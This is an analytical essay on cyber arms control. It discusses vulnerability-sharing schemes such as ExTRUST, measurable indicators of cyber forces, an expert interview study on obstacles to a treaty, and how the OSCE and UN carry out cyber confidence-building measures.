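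Honest states could get wrong results too. Reinhold and colleagues call false matches extremely unlikely, but that calculation covers only random coincidences between hashes or keys. They admit that two different flaws can have the same description, and that two experts may describe one flaw differently. A missed match does little harm, but a false one could persuade a state to give up an exploit that nobody else had. The team warns that states would lose faith in the system if this happened often. They leave to future work the question of whether experts in different places would describe a flaw the same way.

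Even with perfect descriptions of the flaws, the method works only if states want the result. If Red enters flaw 42, it learns that its own hospitals and power stations are exposed to someone else's exploit. But Blue learns the same thing and may report the flaw, and Red would then lose a weapon. If Red keeps 42 off its list, neither state learns anything. A government that values the weapon more than its own protection will leave the flaw out, and no other participant can tell.

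A match also does not oblige any state to disclose the flaw. Red might quietly protect its own systems, or use the exploit while it still works. Red also learns that nobody else in the group has entered flaw 17, which gives it a reason to keep that flaw secret. ExTRUST can therefore build confidence only among states that have already agreed to disclose the flaws they share. It removes an obstacle for those states because none of them has to show its list first.

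### What happens when AI finds the flaws?

The benefit also depends on how much the stockpiles overlap. RAND, an American research institute, made this point in 2017 about whether the US government should keep flaws secret or disclose them. Secrecy gains little if rivals hold the same flaws, but it might be justified if the overlap is small. Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Verification in Cyberspace*, cite RAND's estimate that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile within a year, or fewer than thirty flaws in a stockpile of 500. This estimate gives no reason to expect a large overlap, although it counts public discoveries and doesn't measure how many flaws two secret stockpiles share.

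That estimate predates the 2026 surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws. Reinhold and colleagues mention that AI accelerates the threat but do not work out how it would affect their system, so what follows is inference.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a state could find, and two states search it independently. If each finds 10, they will have one in common on average. After they disclose it, each still has 9. If better tools let each find 50, they will have about 25 in common. ExTRUST would then lead to about 25 disclosures instead of one, but each state would still have about 25 secret flaws, up from 9. The remainder falls back to about 9 only when each state finds 90. Better tools could therefore increase both the number of repairs and the size of the remaining stockpiles.

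The real overlap might be larger, because states that use similar AI models may find the same flaws. But new software would keep adding flaws, so states would have to repeat the comparison often. Software makers can use the same tools and may repair many flaws before any state submits them, which would make hoarding less worthwhile with or without ExTRUST. A state that can replace an exploit quickly would also give up less by reporting one.

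### What could other states measure?

Neither design shows how large a cyber force is or whether it is growing. In their chapter on verification, Reinhold and Reuter look for quantities that could. They favour thresholds for things that instruments can measure, since inspectors cannot count software as they count tanks. They propose five quantities that describe the size of a facility:

- its power supply and current consumption;
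- its cooling capacity and the heat it produces;
- its network bandwidth and the current flow of data;
- the number and capacity of its connections to outside networks;
- the number of staff needed to maintain its systems.

These are hard to disguise, and data centre operators already measure most of them, but they are crude. Reinhold and Reuter recommend them mainly for noticing change over time, such as the construction of a new facility. An earlier report by Mandiant used the expansion of network capacity as one clue to the location of a Chinese army hacking unit. But such measurements have the same weakness as headcounts, since a building full of servers may only process maps or payrolls. Thresholds would also become outdated, because the same 10 kilowatts will power much more computing in a few years.

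Monitors could also record what a force does with its systems, including data about its incoming and outgoing connections, its use of anonymisation services, and its use of exploits for known flaws. The non-involvement assurance would log the same kind of connection data, so a state that had installed one system would already have much of the other. To recognise exploits, monitors would need to analyse the traffic itself, which is more intrusive and could expose secrets. They would also miss exploits for flaws that are not yet public, and attackers can encode known exploits to avoid detection. Reinhold and Reuter reply that most attacks rely on known flaws, and that inspectors can return to stored records later. For an unknown flaw, that could take years, since the RAND study they cite found that such exploits last 6.9 years on average.

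## What would states accept?

Altmann's plan and Reinhold's designs both need governments that want to use them. For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) interviewed ten experts online in December 2021 and January 2022 about what stands in the way of an arms control agreement for cyberspace. The experts came from Germany, the United States and Switzerland, and included researchers on arms control and cybersecurity as well as people involved in policy.

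Reinhold reprints the study in his dissertation and describes its method. The interviewers worked from a prepared list of questions but could reorder them and ask follow-ups. The team then sorted the transcripts under headings such as "dual use" and "verification", most of which came from earlier literature. No second person repeated the sorting to check it.

The published questions are about the main obstacles to a treaty and whether cyber arms control could borrow methods from the Chemical Weapons Convention, such as lists of banned substances and independent inspections. None is about whether a government would publish its cyber doctrine or let foreign officers visit a unit, so the answers are better evidence about limits on weapons than about confidence building.

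### What the experts said

The experts most often raised political will and the lack of definitions. One said that "Countries are still in the exploration mode", meaning that governments are still finding out what cyber tools can do for them and will not give up an advantage they may need later. The expert also expected governments to fear that a rival would sign a treaty and cheat.

More than half of the experts named definitions as a problem, and some thought it was unsolvable. One rejected the word "cyberweapon" because it refers to just a script, which doesn't have to release any physical energy. Another thought a definition was extremely difficult but possible. The difficulty comes largely from dual use, since defenders, spies and attackers can all use the same knowledge of a software flaw. Some experts saw the overlap with espionage as a major problem.

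An expert from a political institution said that any proposal meets the standard objection that "we can't verify this, so it's not going to do any good". The experts gave the same reasons as Reinhold and Reuter for why verification is hard, such as the ease of copying code, and added that inspectors would learn about a state's defences and might use that knowledge to spy on it. One compared this with chemical disarmament, where a military programme needs large plants and hundreds or thousands of tons of material, whereas "on the cyber side it could literally be one laptop". But another recalled that the chemical weapons negotiators had to invent a new procedure, "managed access", before inspections of suspect sites were possible. So the lack of a method today doesn't prove that governments could never agree on one.

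The experts disagreed about attribution mostly because they wanted different things from it. One called it very difficult, and another said that verification would need a globally recognized attribution mechanism. Reinhold and his co-authors are more hopeful about the technical side. They write that attribution seemed a much bigger problem ten years earlier, perhaps an unsolvable one, but that investigators now do it regularly. This progress does not remove Reinhold's worry about hasty retaliation. Attribution still lacks an independent body whose findings rival governments would believe.

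Private companies own most of the networks, and they know more than most governments about software flaws and current threats. Several experts concluded that any system of checks would need the companies' help. This point came mainly from experts at political institutions.

The study concludes that states should regulate conduct and its effects, since they cannot agree on which technology to regulate. One expert thought the realistic option was for the capable states to agree on which targets are acceptable. Another thought only non-binding rules were possible at present. The experts also assumed that a devastating attack would make governments more willing to negotiate.

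### What ten experts can show about governments

A sample like this can show which objections exist and how they relate to each other, but not how many governments hold them, and Reinhold and colleagues say that they did not aim to rank the obstacles. The frequencies also need careful reading, because the answers varied with the topic. Interviewees raised definitions and political will when asked about the main challenges, but brought up verification and dual use more when discussing how to put an agreement into practice.

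All the experts came from the Global North, most had a background in political science, and none was interviewed in Russia or China. The interviews took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Some of the experts had helped write the literature that the team compared the interviews with, so agreement between the two partly reflects the same people's views. The study lists Altmann's work among the texts affected.

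An expert's claim that governments will refuse something is a forecast. It may be a good one, but the agreements governments have signed and carried out are stronger evidence of what they would accept.

### Four tests for three measures

Reinhold and Reuter take four tests from the peace researchers Harald Müller and Niklas Schörnig, who used them to explain when states accept verification. A measure should be:

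1. appropriate, which means that it fits the situation and concentrates on the items the agreement covers;
2. practicable, and able to detect violations;
3. adequate for judging how serious a violation is in military terms;
4. effective, so that neither technical obstacles nor political intentions prevent it from revealing a violation.

Müller and Schörnig wrote these tests for checks on compliance, but the tests can be extended to an exchange of documents if a false or seriously incomplete submission counts as a violation. Reinhold and Reuter do not rate the three measures below, so the ratings are inferences from the obstacles they and others describe.

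| Test | Exchange of doctrine | Exchange of force structure | Inspection of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | Yes. It addresses misreading and reveals no exploits | Yes, if the state breaks down its staff by task | Doubtful. It concerns the weapons but exposes defences too |
| Practicable | Easy to carry out, but a false text may come to light only after an operation | Easy to carry out, and outsiders can check parts of it | No. Inspectors cannot know whether they have seen every copy |
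| Adequate | Weak. A text says little about military strength | Partly. It shows growth better than skill | Good for the tools inspectors see, useless for the rest |
| Effective | No. The state chooses what to leave out | Partly. The state can move its hackers to an intelligence agency | No. The host can hide tools or refuse access |

Force structure is a more useful indicator than one might expect, mainly because people are harder to hide than code. Pleil argues that cyber power depends more on expertise than on equipment. Dual use makes spending alone a poor guide, but a neighbour could combine it with other information, such as the skills a state recruits for, the units it sets up and its contracts with companies that sell offensive tools. Together these might show a trend, though they could not establish what the force is for.

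Inspection also fails against intruders who bring almost no tools of their own. They enter through a legitimate service such as Windows Remote Desktop and use the administrative software they find on the system, a technique known as "living off the land". Pleil notes that Chinese groups increasingly work this way. An inspector at the attackers' headquarters would find little to list, because the capability consists mostly of what the staff know.

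Pleil mentions a precedent for intrusive access. States let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect nuclear facilities, which are also highly sensitive, so secrecy alone need not rule out inspections. But those inspectors can look for physical material, and the precedent offers no method for inspecting code.

Doctrine exchange does badly on two of the four tests and would be nearly worthless as verification. But a confidence-building measure doesn't have to achieve as much as verification does. It can be useful if it gives another government something to ask about and that government gets an answer.

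### What states have carried out

Pleil published her survey of how states carry out cyber CBMs in December 2025, with funding from the German Foundation for Peace Research. It covers six organisations: the OSCE, the UN, the Organization of American States, the ASEAN Regional Forum, the West African community ECOWAS, and the Conference on Interaction and Confidence Building Measures in Asia (CICA). Pleil used documents and expert interviews to grade each measure by what states visibly do. Counting the grades for the OSCE and the UN gives this picture:

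| Grade | OSCE, 16 measures | UN, 8 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Widely implemented | 11 | 5 |
| Implemented, but not widely | 4 | 2 |
| No explicit steps yet | 0 | 1 |
| Not enough data | 1 | 0 |

The OSCE's eleven measures include a glossary of national terms (CBM 9). A Serbian-led project collected more than 2,000 terms, but the OSCE states no longer plan to agree on common definitions, an outcome the interviewed experts would probably have expected.

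Pleil also grades generously by counting activities that serve a measure's purpose as "implicit" implementation, even when states undertake them for different reasons. CBM 6, on laws that help states cooperate against cybercrime, is widely implemented largely because 85 percent of OSCE states have signed or ratified the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which entered into force in 2004, nine years before the OSCE adopted the measure. Of the UN's eight measures, only the directory of contact points has seen substantial explicit work.

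CBM 3, on consultations during a crisis, also has the top grade, but no state has used it in a real case. Germany and Switzerland led the work on its procedures, and states rehearsed them in exercises in 2024 and 2025. The exercises are useful, but they can't show whether a government that suspects an attack would consult before retaliating.

The contact network has a better record. In 2015 only about 60 percent of OSCE states had named a contact point, and now all but one have. The OSCE secretariat tests the network twice a year, sometimes with a simple request to confirm receipt within 24 hours and sometimes with an invented incident that crosses borders. States have also used it in earnest:

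- Kazakhstan asked another state for information during an incident.
- The Czech Republic warned others about malicious activity against hospitals during the pandemic.
- Germany has shared information about major incidents since May 2022, including the 2023 attack on Südwestfalen-IT, a company that provides IT services to municipalities.

These cases show that governments will exchange information about attacks they have suffered, but they include no example of a government explaining its own operation. The contacts usually work for computer emergency teams or foreign ministries rather than cyber commands.

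The exchange of national strategies under CBM 7 is closer to what Altmann has in mind. By 2019 the OSCE's internal platform held more than 200 documents, but states have since used it somewhat less. They also present their policies at meetings of the OSCE's working group, which has a standing agenda item for national updates. Pleil rates CBM 7 as widely implemented but does not assess how much the documents reveal about armed forces.

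The UN's global directory grew from 92 states in May 2024 to about 120 by mid-2025, with roughly 300 contacts. Between 60 and 70 percent of the contacts answered the two test messages in 2024. The UN's disarmament office has no mandate to track whether states carry out the measures, and relies on what they report. A separate UN survey covers how governments follow the recommendations on responsible conduct. Governments may publish their answers, but only the Czech Republic has done so.

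The other organisations have done less in most respects. All twelve ECOWAS members named contact points soon after they adopted the measure in 2024, but work on the other two ECOWAS measures has barely begun. The ASEAN Regional Forum mostly holds one or two workshops a year, and political disputes have blocked many others. China and Russia coordinate CICA's work, which has also consisted of workshops. So Russia is willing to take part in cyber confidence building, at least where it can help choose the topics.

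### Confidence building during a war

Russia's war against Ukraine has damaged the OSCE, which works by consensus. Pleil reports that its work on cybersecurity continues to some extent while other areas of cooperation are blocked. Germany says it began sharing more information through the contact network because of the heightened tensions. Denmark told the UN working group in 2022 that Russia's aggression, including its malicious cyber operations, ran directly counter to confidence building. Both reactions make sense, because states have more need to communicate during a war but less reason to believe each other's promises of restraint.

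The United States and Russia had earlier set up a working group and several lines of communication for cyber incidents. One connected their emergency teams, another used their nuclear risk reduction centres, and a third was a direct telephone line between senior officials. Pleil writes that these agreements lasted until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014. Bilateral measures can be more detailed than those of a large organisation, but they depend on a single relationship.

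Even a working channel can cause friction. At the UN in late 2024, France warned other states not to overuse the new directory. In February 2025 Germany complained, in a joint statement with France, about repeated identical requests concerning alleged malicious activity. It said the requests seemed aimed at "spamming" their cybersecurity agencies.

States have little interest in new measures. In 2017 the OSCE states decided to work on their existing sixteen for the time being rather than add more. Most UN members now prefer to do the same with their eight, although the OEWG's final report allows for additions under the new Global Mechanism. Western states opposed Iran's proposal for a measure on unhindered access to the market for secure technology, partly because it might help countries under sanctions. A proposal on military cyber capabilities would have to compete for attention in the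 same forum, and an earlier proposal for openness about these capabilities won little support.

### The case for doubt

The literature that Reinhold and his co-authors reviewed gives several reasons to expect states to refuse. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning argued in 2001 that verification would require a degree of interference that few if any states would accept. Other writers point out that defenders have to study methods of attack, so a government may see any limit on offensive tools as a threat to its defence. Louise Arimatsu, a specialist in international law, doubted that a global ban would reduce risk enough to justify the cost of enforcing it. Robert Litwak and Meg King suggested that authoritarian governments might want to keep "patriotic hackers", who attack for their country without belonging to its forces.

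Most of these objections are to bans and compulsory inspections. They are much weaker against an exchange of doctrines, which limits no research and requires few resources. The objection about hackers still applies, because a state that relies on them could mislead others even if it described its official cyber force truthfully.

Another objection, which the study attributes to Roßner, applies directly to confidence building. The concern is that checks meant to make up for a lack of trust can create new mistrust, because each side suspects the inspectors of spying. Altmann's cautious ratings for visits and inspections fit this concern. A government might therefore accept a measure in principle and then turn down every request made under it.

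More broadly, military cyber tools are becoming a normal part of national power. Pleil notes that several states' national strategies explicitly mention "offensive cyber capabilities". A government that has told its voters and allies that it needs such capabilities has little reason to accept limits on them. It might still explain how it intends to use them, if only because an opponent is unlikely to be deterred by a force it knows nothing about.

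### Publishing without an agreement

Some states already publish part of what a doctrine exchange would contain. Those references to offensive capabilities are a form of disclosure, as is Leinhos's published description of what German cyber forces might do at the start of a conflict. In 2021, Germany published its position on how international law applies in cyberspace. Pleil describes such statements as a common unilateral confidence-building measure, and a growing number of states issue them. Other governments can learn from them which operations a state considers unlawful and when it might feel entitled to respond.

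The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) also collects such documents in its public Cyber Policy Portal, which covers all 193 UN members and held more than 1,500 documents by the end of 2023. UNIDIR gathers them from official public sources or receives them from governments. Many concern civilian cybersecurity or crime rather than military forces, but the portal makes it easier to see which governments have explained their policies and which have not.

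A government that publishes unilaterally doesn't need to seek consensus or wait for its rivals. But it can also choose a flattering account, and readers abroad have no agreed occasion to question it. The OSCE's exchange under CBM 7 provides that occasion, and the government most worried by the text may have a seat in the working group.
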